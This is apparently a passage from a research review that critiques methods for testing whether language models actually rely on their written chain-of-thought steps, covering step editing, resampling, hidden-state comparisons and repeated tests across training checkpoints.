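The clearest case of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K. It solved 2% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote its steps, but removing one sentence from those steps changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model benefits from the structure of the reasoning rather than its content.

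A simpler explanation is that the remaining sentences still contained the result. In the paper's medical example, the last of 11 steps states the diagnosis and answer B. A model that relied only on the text would still choose B after step 3 was removed. A fairer test would also remove the conclusion and every sentence that restates it.

The accuracy gains are uncertain too. Kimi scored 0% on the two-choice review task in all three direct-answer formats the researchers tried. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the direct prompts probably failed to produce usable answers. The distinction between a useful chain and a necessary sentence is still sound, as Lanham and colleagues showed on LogiQA and HellaSwag, but these numbers don't measure how common each combination is.

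### Tests in combination

Editing a step and resampling from it have different weaknesses, so together they can separate explanations that neither can separate alone.

| Editing the step changes the answer | Resampling shows an effect | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The step was decisive, and the model might not have written it |
| Yes | No | The model needs the step but would have written it anyway |
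| No | Yes | The model normally uses the step but corrects or bypasses the edit |
| No | No | The model does not use the step, has another copy of its content, or would have written it anyway and repairs the edit |

The last row needs a further test, in which the researcher alters every written copy. If the answer still doesn't change and the model writes no correction, the remaining sources are the question and what the model has stored in its weights.

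Editing the question at the same time can distinguish between these. Suppose the recipe is now for 12 people, the only written step gives 2 eggs per person instead of 1.5, and the model has to answer immediately. An answer of 24 follows the false step. An answer of 18 comes from the question, whether the model ignored the step or silently corrected it. An answer of 15 follows neither edit and suggests a memorised answer or a shortcut. Any other number may mean that the edits disrupted the model or that it could not finish the calculation. Xin's restriction to problems with correct earlier steps partly addresses the model's possible inability to finish, and a run from the same point without the edit would address the rest.

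Measurements of hidden states cannot replace these interventions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active after a chain of thought. The overlap was generally high. But in cases with above-average overlap, removing the shared features was only 8% more likely than usual to strongly reduce the probability of the answer. Even a strong effect would show only that the direct answer depends on those features, not that the written steps produced them.

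### Errors that change during training

These studies all tested finished models. Repeating a test at successive checkpoints removes the risk of relying on a single unrepresentative checkpoint. It also makes a constant error less harmful. If an edit always understates dependence by the same proportion, a sharp fall in the measured value still indicates a real fall.

However, the error may change during training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work. Planted errors would then change fewer answers, and the model would appear to have stopped using its steps when it had only become better at correcting them. Chains that grow longer during training may also repeat more of their intermediate results. Researchers therefore have to classify the corrections and change every copy of an edited result at each checkpoint. Jin and colleagues similarly repeated their answer-preserving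 edits before and after COCONUT lost its responsiveness.

Testing more checkpoints does not help with redundancy that is present throughout training. If a model always has two copies of a number, a test that changes only one copy will give a low result at every checkpoint.

The number of consequential steps found by resampling could fall during training even if the model still used every step it wrote. As the model becomes more accurate, responses resampled from the start are more likely to reach the right answer, which leaves less room for any step to raise that probability.
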